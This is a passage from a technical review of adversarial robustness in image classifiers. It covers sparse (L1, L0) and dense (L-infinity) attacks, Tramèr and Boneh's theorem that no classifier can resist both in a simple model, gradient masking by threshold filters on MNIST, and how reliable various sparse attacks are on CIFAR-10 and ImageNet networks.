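The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data. The second, the Barron semi-norm, measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent the function f. The coefficient α is the ratio of weight decay to attack budget in the limit. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to the L1 norm of the weights plus α times their L2 norm.

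The theorem shows why the preference for few coordinates can persist in a non-linear network. It does not imply that every image has a small set of decisive pixels, because the penalty applies to an average over images. Training can also reduce that average by making the gradient zero at many images and leaving it nonzero only near the decision boundary.

The theorem's setting differs from that of the networks under attack in two further ways. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, not the usual version with the usual loss, and it describes the limit as the budget approaches zero. It does not address the experimental finding that concentration kept increasing as the budget grew.

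### What happens when an L1 attacker may not make large changes?

Another way to test whether a network depends on a few coordinates is to cap how much an L1 attacker can change each one. If the network does depend on a few, the attacker should concentrate its budget there, and the cap should make the attack much less successful. If many coordinates matter about equally, the attacker can spread the same budget over more of them with little loss of success.

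In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran this experiment with L1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. They capped the change to each coordinate at values from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each network and attack, they looked for the smallest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate, measured on images the network originally classified correctly.

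The attacks were SLIDE; APGD-L1, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest successful L1 change. At every step, the capped versions projected the perturbation back within both limits, so the attack could move part of its budget to other coordinates. On a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, the capped APGD-L1 succeeded on 92.2% of images, but it succeeded on only 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbation.

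In all 18 combinations of six standard networks and three attacks, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each coordinate was enough to keep 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, for example, APGD-L1 succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. L1 attacks on standard networks therefore do not need to make large changes to a handful of coordinates.

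The capped perturbations were still sparse compared with a dense attack. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker can use up an L1 budget of 20 on 1,275 coordinates, less than 1% of an ImageNet image. The experiment therefore shows only that the attacker has more than a few effective coordinates to choose from, not that all coordinates matter equally.

Results for the L-infinity-trained networks, both XCiT-S12, differed between the two attacks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, APGD-L1 lost more than a tenth of its successes under every cap, even 64/255. This is what we would expect if the networks relied on few coordinates. SLIDE, however, kept at least 95% of its success rate with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

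The ImageNet figures are based on very few successful attacks. XCiT classified 731 images correctly, and APGD-L1 fooled it on 152 of them (20.8%), while SLIDE fooled it on only 44 (6.0%). Against standard ImageNet networks, the three attacks had success rates of 63.5% to 89.7%. SLIDE missed at least 108 images that an L1 attack can break, so its result describes a small group that may be unusually easy to attack. A cap of 4/255 also keeps every perturbation within the usual L-infinity training budget for ImageNet, so these are probably images that the training had failed to protect.

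APGD-L1 is not fully reliable here either. On a standard vision transformer, it succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack would succeed at least as often without it. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed many successful perturbations, and errors of this size could easily change which cap reaches 95% on XCiT.

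The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training, because Shirian and colleagues tested neither a standard XCiT nor an L-infinity-trained ResNet.

The main problem is that L-infinity training should produce the APGD-L1 result whether or not the network relies on few pixels, and better attacks would not change that. The network learns to resist small changes to every coordinate, and a tight cap allows only small changes. We would therefore expect the attacker to need larger changes even if all the coordinates mattered equally.

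### How far from the image does a linear description hold?

The gradient at an image can predict the effect of a sparse attack only if the network stays close to linear over the whole perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack gives some evidence that this holds near the data. Letting the attacker mix L1 and L-infinity perturbations, rather than choose one or the other, lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only slightly.

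For comparison, they also mixed L-infinity perturbations with small rotations and shifts, a combination that can be stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier. This mixture reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%, a loss of 9.7 points. Mixing L1 and L-infinity perturbations reduced accuracy by only 3.1 points, as we would expect if the network were nearly linear. The smaller loss does not prove that it is, since a mixed attack may also gain little against a non-linear network.

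Bhusal and colleagues' results also suggest that L-infinity-trained networks have steadier gradients near the data. When they added random noise to the images without changing the predicted label, the gradient maps of these networks changed less than those of standard networks.

We can't infer much from this about changing 20 pixels by the full range. Such a change can be more than seven times the L1 budget of the mixed-attack test. Its straight-line distance can be about nine times that of moving every coordinate by the test's L-infinity budget. Longer moves usually cross more borders between a ReLU network's linear regions. The network in the mixed-attack test had also trained on L1 perturbations, so it had learned from some fairly large changes, unlike an L-infinity-trained network.

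The gradient at a clean image can be badly misleading, as the threshold filters in Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained MNIST network show. For a black pixel, such a filter has zero gradient until the pixel's brightness exceeds the training budget. The gradient at the clean image therefore doesn't reveal that the filter starts to respond beyond that point.

### Few important pixels, or unfamiliar inputs?

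There are thus two explanations for why a few large changes can fool an L-infinity-trained network. The network may rely heavily on a few pixels, so that changing them removes most of its evidence for the correct label. Or it may rely on many pixels but respond erratically to extreme values, because training never penalised its behaviour there. The two explanations predict different results in several experiments:

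| Experiment | If the network relies on few pixels | If it responds erratically to large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the change to a fixed set of pixels gradually | The score moves steadily from the start | The score barely moves at first, then changes abruptly |
| Replace the pixels with the largest gradients by ordinary colours from nearby | The label often changes | The label rarely changes |
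| Compare the pixels in successful attacks with those that have the largest gradients | They largely overlap | They overlap little |
| Add random large changes to a few pixels during L-infinity training | Robustness to sparse attacks improves little | Robustness improves markedly |

The available evidence is indirect. Bhusal and colleagues used the ROAD test, which removes pixels in the order of their attributions and measures how quickly accuracy falls. A higher score means a faster fall. With Integrated Gradients attributions, L-infinity training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but hardly changed it on Fashion-MNIST.

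The higher scores may mean that these networks rely more on the pixels with the largest attributions, or only that the attributions rank the pixels more accurately. Because the score averages over many levels of removal, it does not show what happens when 20 pixels change.

The behaviour of sparse attacks, however, suggests that these networks are not nearly linear over such large changes. On the three L-infinity-trained convolutional networks for ImageNet, GRS's gradient-guided swaps eventually became less useful than random ones. The gradient should have been a better guide if the networks were nearly linear, although by then the attack may already have made the best swaps the gradient identified.

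Both explanations could be partly true, and their relative importance may differ between networks. The gradual change in the first row of the table would be the easiest experiment to run on public models. An experimenter could scale successful 20-pixel perturbations from zero to full size and compare the network's score at each step with the score predicted from the gradient at the clean image. Repeating this on standard and L2-trained networks of the same architecture would show whether any departure from the prediction is specific to L-infinity training.

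## Can any classifier resist both kinds of attack?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, no classifier can do better than guessing against both an L-infinity attack and an L1 attack. Their proof also covers an attacker who changes a single coordinate. It relies on conditions that photographs probably do not meet, so it shows how the two kinds of robustness can conflict, but not that they must conflict in every image classifier.

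### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced the model to study the conflict between clean accuracy and L-infinity robustness. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 coordinates, called features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

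The strong feature x₀ equals the label most of the time. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted only slightly from zero towards the label. If η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so it largely cancels when a classifier adds them up. The sum is on average α standard deviations from zero in the label's direction, and with α = 3 its sign is correct more than 99% of the time.

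An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that together they indicate the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most δp₀/(1 − p₀). If p₀ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

They also worked out how training affects a linear support vector machine in this model, for α of at least 4 and p₀ of at most 0.975. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. L-infinity adversarial training gives an accuracy of p₀ with and without the attack, for any budget below 1. A classifier can only do this by relying on x₀, so an attacker can fool the L-infinity-trained classifier by changing that one coordinate.

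### Why the two accuracies sum to at most 1

Tramèr and Boneh call two threat models mutually exclusive perturbations if robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. With two classes, every classifier then has an error rate of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two attacks. A classifier that outputs +1 for every input also has an error rate of 1/2.

Their Theorem 1 concerns an L-infinity attack with a budget of 2η and an L1 attack with a budget of 2. If R∞ and R₁ are the error rates of a classifier f under these attacks, then for every f

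$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

The proof compares two mixed distributions. In mixture A, the strong feature is distributed as if the label were +1 and the weak features as if it were −1. In mixture B, it is the other way round.

1. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by −2yη and leaves x₀ alone. Examples with the label +1 now follow mixture A, and those with the label −1 follow mixture B.
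2. The L1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of size 2, and leaves the weak features alone. Examples with the label +1 now follow mixture B, and those with the label −1 follow mixture A.
3. Let a be the probability that f answers +1 on mixture A, and b the probability that it answers +1 on mixture B. Under the L-infinity attack, +1 is the right answer on A and the wrong one on B, so the accuracy is ½(1 + a − b).
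4. Under the L1 attack, +1 is the right answer on B and the wrong one on A, so the accuracy is ½(1 + b − a).
5. The two accuracies sum to exactly 1. A stronger attack within the same budgets can only lower them, so the sum is at most 1.

The classifier receives the same inputs in both cases, but the correct answers are opposite. The proof does not restrict the classifier f, so the limit also applies to deep networks and to classifiers built with exact knowledge of the distribution, which means more training data would not help.

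### A worked example

With d = 10,000 weak features, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.03 and the L-infinity budget is 0.06. The table gives the accuracy of five classifiers in percent. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever attack works on each example. The two classifiers that combine features use only the sign of x₀ and divide the sum of the weak features by √d, so the scaled sum averages 3 in the direction of the label.

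| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 0.06 | L1, 2 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 | 99.86 | 0.13 |
| x₀ alone | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with x₀ weighted 0.49 (best clean accuracy) | 99.95 | 0.6 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Both, with x₀ weighted 3 | 97.5 | 47.5 | 49.6 | 47.1 |
| Always +1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The L1 attack barely affects the sum of the weak features. The sum is 300 units from zero on average, and an L1 budget of 2 can move it by only 2. The L-infinity attack moves it by 600, which leaves it an average of 300 units on the wrong side of zero. The classifier that reads x₀ is instead vulnerable to the L1 attack, which can change x₀ by 2 and so always reverse its sign. The L-infinity attack can change x₀ by only 0.06, which is too little to alter its sign.

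Using both kinds of feature raises clean accuracy, but the theorem still applies. Giving x₀ more weight raises accuracy under one attack only by lowering it under the other.

The last column depends on whether the two attacks break the same examples. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) points out that the error under either attack is at least the larger of the two separate errors, and reaches 1 if one attack or the other breaks each example. With x₀ weighted 3, the attacks break almost the same examples, so accuracy under either attack stays close to 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

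### What if the attacker may change only one coordinate?

The L1 attack in Tramèr and Boneh's proof changes only x₀, so the same argument rules out robustness to both the L-infinity attack and an L0 attack on one coordinate, provided that the L0 attack can move x₀ by 2. Tramèr and Boneh do not state this L0 version.

The budgets in the worked example are close to the usual ones for images. If we rescale x₀ so that −1 is black and +1 is white, a change of 2 spans the full pixel range, and the L-infinity budget of 0.06 becomes 0.03 of that range, slightly less than 8/255. The model still differs from real images because its normally distributed features have no upper or lower limit.

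In this model, a classifier can resist sparse attacks if it doesn't also have to resist L-infinity attacks. If an attacker may change 20 coordinates by up to 2 each, the sum of the weak features moves by at most 40, and classifying by that sum is still 99.5% accurate. This depends on the limit of 2. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, notes that without such a limit, an L0 budget of one coordinate can cause a large robust error in the worst case.

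In *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) studied attackers who may change k coordinates by any amount. A linear classifier fails completely even when k is 1, because one large enough value can outweigh all the others. Their alternative multiplies each coordinate by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest.

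When every feature is equally weak, this truncated sum completely cancels the effect of the attack in the limit of large d, as long as k grows more slowly than √(d/log d). Once k reaches √d log d, no classifier can beat guessing in that limit. The guarantee is useful only when d is very large. For 10,000 features and one changed coordinate, the upper bound on the error is about 61%, which is higher than the error from guessing.

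In another of their examples, one feature is more informative than the rest, and the best defence ignores it. A classifier that uses this feature can withstand attacks on up to roughly d^(1/3) coordinates, while one that ignores it can withstand attacks on up to roughly d^(1/2). By contrast, L-infinity training in the model of Tsipras and colleagues keeps the strong feature and discards the weak ones.

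### Other pairs of norms

Tramèr and Boneh extend Theorem 1 to other pairs of dual norms, the pairs that fix a linear classifier's distance to its boundary. Reversing the weak features means changing d coordinates by 2η each, and the size of that change in the Lp norm is

$$2\eta\,d^{1/p}=2\alpha\,d^{\frac1p-\frac12}$$

This grows with the number of features when p is below 2 and shrinks when p is above 2. Reversing x₀ always costs 2. For the worked example, the costs are:

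| Norm | Reversing all the weak features | Reversing x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 600 | 2 |
| L1.5 | 27.8 | 2 |
| L2 | 6 | 2 |
| L3 | 1.29 | 2 |
| L-infinity | 0.06 | 2 |

Therefore, a classifier also cannot resist both an L1.5 attack with a budget of 2 and an L3 attack with a budget of 1.3. L2 is the dividing line, where the budget needed to reverse the weak features does not depend on how many there are.

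The proof requires only that one attack reverses x₀ and another reverses the weak features, so it also applies to attacks that aren't limited by a norm. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for a spatial attack, which uses rotations and shifts that can move x₀ to one of N positions among the weak features. With N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has less than 10% error under the L-infinity attack and another has less than 10% under the spatial attack. They estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

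### How much smaller must the budgets be?

The theorem requires each attack to reverse its group of features, not just erase the information in it. If the L-infinity budget in the worked example falls from 0.06 to 0.03, the attacker can bring the average of the weak features to zero but not past it. A classifier that gives x₀ a weight of 1.5 then keeps about 89% accuracy against an attacker who can use either this attack or the L1 attack. With an L-infinity budget of 0.045 and a weight of 2.25, accuracy is about 73%.

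The L1 budget has a much sharper threshold. Since x₀ is always exactly +1 or −1 on clean examples, a classifier can recognise most altered values. It could trust x₀ when its absolute value is between 0.94 and 1.06, the range an L-infinity attacker can reach, and use the sum of the weak features otherwise. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1.9 can move x₀ from 1 to −0.9 at most, and the classifier would then ignore x₀ and use the weak features. Its accuracy against either attack is about 95%, even with the full L-infinity budget of 0.06. At an L1 budget of 2, the attacker can move x₀ from 1 to −1, a clean value, and no classifier can resist both attacks. The change would be more gradual if the strong feature varied from example to example, as features of photographs do.

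Tramèr and Boneh's example of a non-linear classifier that resists the two separate attacks but not their mixtures also uses a smaller L-infinity budget, 1.5η instead of 2η. It has α = 2, a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time, and an L1 budget of 3. The classifier is

$$f(x)=\text{sign}\left(3\,\text{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\right)$$

When x₀ is right, it contributes 3 towards the correct label and the weak features contribute 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The L-infinity attack lowers the total by 6, leaving an average of 1. The L1 attack reverses x₀'s contribution, which also leaves an average of about 1. The classifier is therefore right more often than not under either attack.

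Their bound of 35% on the classifier's error is slightly too low for the smallest case they allow, 200 weak features. The proof assumes the attacker uses 2 of the L1 budget on x₀, although just over 1 is enough to reverse its sign. Using the rest on a weak feature raises the error to about 37%, and the 35% bound holds only with about 750 or more weak features. The conclusion still holds because 37% is well below 50%.

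A mixed attacker can erase both groups at once, which is enough to defeat this and every other classifier. An attacker limited to one method always leaves one group intact, so they must make the other group indicate the wrong class.

### Two concentric spheres

An earlier result, from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018), concerns robustness to L2 and L-infinity attacks. It assumes that each class lies on its own surface and that the surfaces do not overlap. The attacker may start from any point on a surface. A classifier's robustness is the smallest distance from any of these points to its decision boundary.

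The example has one class on a sphere of radius r₁ and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both in L2 distance is the sphere halfway between them. A point on the L-infinity equivalent can be found by placing a cube on top of the inner sphere and growing it until its corners touch the outer one. The cube's centre is equally far from both classes in L-infinity distance, so it lies on the L-infinity boundary.

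If the two spheres have radii of 1 and 3, the halfway sphere is at an L2 distance of 1 from each class. In about 10,000 dimensions, the centre of the cube is 0.028 from the inner sphere. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a cube's corners get further from its centre as the number of dimensions, d, grows. A classifier that learns the L-infinity boundary is therefore vulnerable to very small L2 attacks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on such spheres with a robust L-infinity loss and found that L2 robustness fell as the number of dimensions grew.

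They conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The spheres example does not establish this under their own definition of robustness, because the halfway sphere is optimal for both L2 and L-infinity. Moving a point from either class to that sphere takes an L2 change of at least 1, and hence an L-infinity change of at least 1/√n in n dimensions. No boundary can guarantee a larger L-infinity distance for both classes, because their closest points are only 2/√n apart in that norm. The example shows that aiming only for L-infinity robustness can needlessly sacrifice L2 robustness, which is a weaker result than Theorem 1.

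Schott and colleagues described Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network as overfitting to the L-infinity norm, because L0 attacks reduced its accuracy to 0% and L2 attacks reduced it to 35%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network did exactly what it was trained to do, and Tramèr and Boneh agree. This fairly defends the training method, but it doesn't show that the weakness was unavoidable.

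### What would have to be true of photographs?

Theorem 1 would apply to photographs only if all the evidence about the label fell into two groups, one that an L-infinity attack can reverse and one that a sparse attack can reverse. A third group that survives both attacks is enough to escape the limit. Suppose we add 100 features of medium strength to the worked example, each with a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum gives 99.2% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 99.7% under the L1 attack. But an attacker who could change 20 of these features by 2 each would reduce the accuracy to about 16%. Whether features survive therefore depends on the attack budgets as well as the data.

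The shape of a large object might be such a feature, since it affects many pixels and often has strong contrast. A person can still recognise most photographs after every pixel has changed by up to 8/255, or after 20 pixels have changed colour, so some evidence of what the image shows must remain after each attack. Tsipras and colleagues caution against relying too much on human vision. People are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models also use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision can therefore show that some robustness to both attacks is possible, but not that a classifier can combine it with the highest clean accuracy.

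The weak features in the model are also independent, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Suppose each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image were an independent weak feature with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If their sum classified 99.87% of images correctly, an L-infinity attacker would need to change each coordinate by 6.9/255 to reverse the features, which is within the usual budget. If the coordinates instead came in groups of ten identical values, there would be only about 307 independent features. Each would need a stronger signal to give the same accuracy, and reversing them would take a change of about 22/255.

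Tsipras and colleagues checked whether linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved as their model predicted. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. This supports the idea that L-infinity training discards weak features, but the experiment did not test whether the remaining features are all vulnerable to sparse attacks.

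*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that such conflicts are not inevitable for real images. The distributions of the two classes overlap in the model, but in CIFAR-10 the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Test images are at least 0.220 from every training image of another class. The paper proves that when classes are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust.

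Their measurements cover only L-infinity distances, but we can extend the argument to an attacker with a choice of methods. No classifier can be right on two images with different labels if the attacker can turn both into the same picture. This can happen in three ways, assuming budgets of 8/255 and 20 pixels:

| Attack on one image | Attack on the other | The two images must differ by |
|---|---|---|
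| Dense | Dense | At most 16/255 in every coordinate |
| Sparse | Sparse | At most 40 pixels |
| Dense | Sparse | At most 8/255 in every coordinate, outside at most 20 pixels |

The separation of 0.212, about 54/255, rules out the dense–dense case for the CIFAR-10 training images. It does not rule out the other cases, because two images could differ by 0.212 at one pixel and be identical everywhere else. But two different photographs will almost always differ noticeably in far more than 40 pixels. Theorem 1 relies on the dense–sparse case, which would require pairs of photographs with different labels that are nearly identical apart from 20 pixels.

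This would be straightforward to check on a real dataset. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) gives a way to calculate the lowest error any classifier can reach under attack for two classes, and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends this kind of calculation to several classes. Yang and colleagues report that earlier calculations of this type gave a lower bound of zero on standard datasets at typical budgets. Running these calculations with both threat models at once would show whether the dataset contains images that make some error unavoidable.

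Tramèr and Boneh's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that a classifier can resist both kinds of attack to some degree, at least at the budgets they used. Their network kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either attack, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. They write that simple distributions like theirs "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They hypothesize that current models are vulnerable because the models learn superficial statistics of the data that share some properties with these distributions.

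Even if a classifier that resists both attacks exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' construction requires the distance from any input to every possible image of each class, and a finite training set gives only a rough estimate of this. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that in some settings where a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If image classification is such a setting, a dataset like CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates per image and only 50,000 training images, would be too small.

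## When does a classifier only look robust to sparse attacks?

A classifier looks more robust than it is when the attacks in a test miss perturbations that would have fooled it. On MNIST, L-infinity training causes such misses because the trained network's gradient does not show which pixels are most vulnerable. On colour photographs, the misses usually come from flaws in the attacks. Some choose pixels badly, and some L1 attacks leave part of their budget unused because they do not properly account for the limits on pixel values.

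### Threshold filters on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh ran two types of attack on their MNIST networks, with an L1 budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2. SLIDE (for L1) and PGD (for L2) follow the gradient, with 100 steps and 40 restarts. The Pointwise Attack (for L1) and the Boundary Attack (for L2) use only the network's predicted label. They start from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and bring it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

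The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images. The columns for all attacks include one further gradient-based attack in each norm.

| Training | SLIDE, L1 | Pointwise, L1 | All L1 attacks | PGD, L2 | Boundary, L2 | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| L-infinity | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
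| L2 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| All three norms | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

Under SLIDE alone, L-infinity training appears to raise L1 accuracy from 13.0% to 66.9%. The gain disappears under all the L1 attacks together, where the standard network keeps 12.4% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one 12.1%. L2 PGD alone is just as misleading, giving the L-infinity-trained network 78.1% accuracy when all the L2 attacks together reduce it to 11.3%. The Pointwise Attack does far worse than SLIDE on the standard network but far better on the L-infinity-trained one, which is a sign of gradient masking rather than of a generally stronger attack.

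The cause is in the network's first layer:

1. Most MNIST pixels are black background, and an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise them to 0.3 at most.
2. The three threshold filters in this layer each have a single large weight, while all the other filters have very small weights. A threshold filter's output stays at zero until the pixel value passes about 0.3 or 0.7, and then rises in a straight line.
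3. In Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, one of these filters computes about 1.34 × (x − 0.3) for a pixel value x above 0.3. Its output is 0 for a black pixel, still 0 at a value of 0.3, and 0.94 for a white pixel.
4. At a black pixel, these filters have zero gradient. The small-weight filters still respond, but their gradient does not indicate which background pixels would do the most damage if they turned white.
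5. An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten background pixels white. SLIDE changes the coordinates with the largest gradients, so it has little to go on when choosing those ten. The Pointwise Attack makes large changes and checks the label, so the flat stretch between 0 and 0.3 does not hinder it.

L-infinity PGD never reaches these steps because, within its budget, the filters stay off at black pixels and on at white ones. The loss is therefore smooth and the gradient is reliable. Under L-infinity attack, PGD left this network with 91.1% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack left it with 98.5%. A network's measured accuracy can therefore be believable in the norm it was trained on but far too high in others.

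Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two example images along the directions that PGD and a gradient-free attack found. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack's successful perturbation was at right angles to PGD's. They reject Li and colleagues' earlier explanation that the network's small gradients were to blame, because these would not explain why PGD still works in the L-infinity norm.

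Threshold filters probably also explain why two gradient-based attacks with 15 pixels largely failed on Mądry and colleagues' network, while the gradient-free CornerSearch succeeded on every image.

### Can training on several norms prevent the masking?

Training against L1 and L2 attacks as well did not remove the masking. The network in the last row of the table trained on whichever of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks did the most damage to each image, and it also learned threshold filters. Its accuracy is 75.7% under L2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, and 56.0% under all the L2 attacks together.

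Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the training attack finds. A network can achieve this by becoming robust or by making the attack fail. In the table, the L-infinity-trained network withstands L2 PGD better than the network trained on L2 PGD, by 78.1% to 74.7%. Threshold filters would thus have satisfied the L2 training objective better, despite being a much worse defence, but L2 training happened not to find them. When the training includes L-infinity attacks, the filters help against those attacks and, as a side effect, hide the L1 and L2 weaknesses.

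Researchers had thought that training against a strong multi-step attack would prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead, which would take a lot of computation, or extending methods that prove robustness so that they cover several norms.

The masking does not carry over to their CIFAR-10 networks. The gradient-based attack, SLIDE, was much stronger there, leaving the L-infinity-trained network with 19.4% accuracy, compared with 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack. Other CIFAR-10 defences do mask their gradients. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested one by Xiao and colleagues that had 79.4% clean accuracy. With an L1 budget of 12 and few steps, six white-box attacks left it with between 33.3% and 78.9% accuracy. The black-box Square Attack left it with 20.2%.

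### Why are full pixel changes hard to predict?

Sparse attacks also miss many perturbations on networks without threshold filters. Zhong and Liu found that with enough steps, Sparse-RS, which makes random swaps, beats their gradient-based sPGD on L-infinity-trained and sparse-trained CIFAR-10 networks. They attribute this to the non-convex L0 set. After each gradient step, sPGD must project the perturbation back to at most 20 pixels, which can move it in a direction very different from the gradient.

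The shape of the set is the same whichever network is attacked, but sPGD beats Sparse-RS on the L1- and L2-trained networks in the same tests, so something about the networks must also be part of the explanation.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* identifies a second difficulty, which does depend on the network. The gradient gives a first-order prediction that treats the network as linear around the current image. This is accurate for small changes, but a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white in one step.

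Let the margin m be the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other, so that the attack succeeds when m is negative. Suppose the attack changes one more pixel, i, by v. If gᵢ is the gradient of the margin at that pixel, the predicted change in the margin is gᵢ·v. The true change Δm satisfies

$$|\Delta m-g_i\cdot v|\le\frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

where C is the number of colour channels and λᵢ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes. The error comes from this change in the gradient along the way, so it is at most λᵢ/2 times the squared length of v. For a full pixel change, that squared length can be as large as C.

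Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a pixel will lower the margin by 0.5, and λᵢ is 1. With three channels, the error can be up to 1.5, so the margin could fall by as much as 2 or rise by as much as 1. If the attacker moved each channel by only 8/255 instead of the full range, the predicted effect would be about 32 times smaller, but the maximum error would be about 1,000 times smaller. A dense attack makes small changes like this to many pixels at once, so the errors can add up, but it moves in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

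The bound alone does not show how bad the predictions are, because nobody has estimated λᵢ for these networks. ReLU networks also satisfy the bound's smoothness assumption only piecewise. The same paper therefore tested the predictions directly by running a sparse search on images outside the evaluation set and stopping just before step 1,000. For each network, it took 64 images that the search had not yet broken and compared the predicted and true effects of changing each additional pixel.

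| Networks | Correlation between predicted and true margin change |
|---|---|
| Five L-infinity-trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Four L2-trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | −0.09 |
| sAT, CIFAR-10 | −0.29 |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | −0.13 |
| Four L-infinity-trained, ImageNet | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Standard, ImageNet | −0.21 |

With a correlation of 0.19, the predictions account for less than 4% of the variation in the true effects. On sAT and sTRADES, the two networks trained with sPGD, pixels with a better predicted effect tend to be worse choices. These figures come from images that had survived almost 1,000 steps, and the gradient may predict the true effects more accurately on images that break sooner.

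The largest predicted drops in the margin are often the least accurate. On Gowal's L-infinity-trained network, changing the highest-ranked pixel was predicted to lower the margin by 0.46 on average, but lowered it by only 0.07. On Wong's ImageNet network, changing one of the top 0.1% of pixels was predicted to lower the margin by 0.08, but raised it by 0.05.

The gradient's sign is more useful than its size. Each pixel has eight extreme colours, in which every channel is at its minimum or maximum. On the five L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the colour indicated by the gradient's signs was the best of the eight in 26 to 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. On sAT and sTRADES, the signs did no better than chance.

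### Where do the individual attacks fail?

The same paper ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 20 pixels. Its results, as robust accuracy in percent, show how much the choice of attack matters. sPGD has two entries because its two versions use different gradients to update the colours.

| Network | PGD0 | sigma-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, L-infinity | 23.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 and 15.7 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
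| Sehwag, L-infinity | 21.4 | 23.4 | 10.0 and 14.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Cui, L-infinity | 27.6 | 20.1 | 9.1 and 15.2 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Wang, L-infinity | 25.7 | 18.8 | 8.7 and 14.2 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
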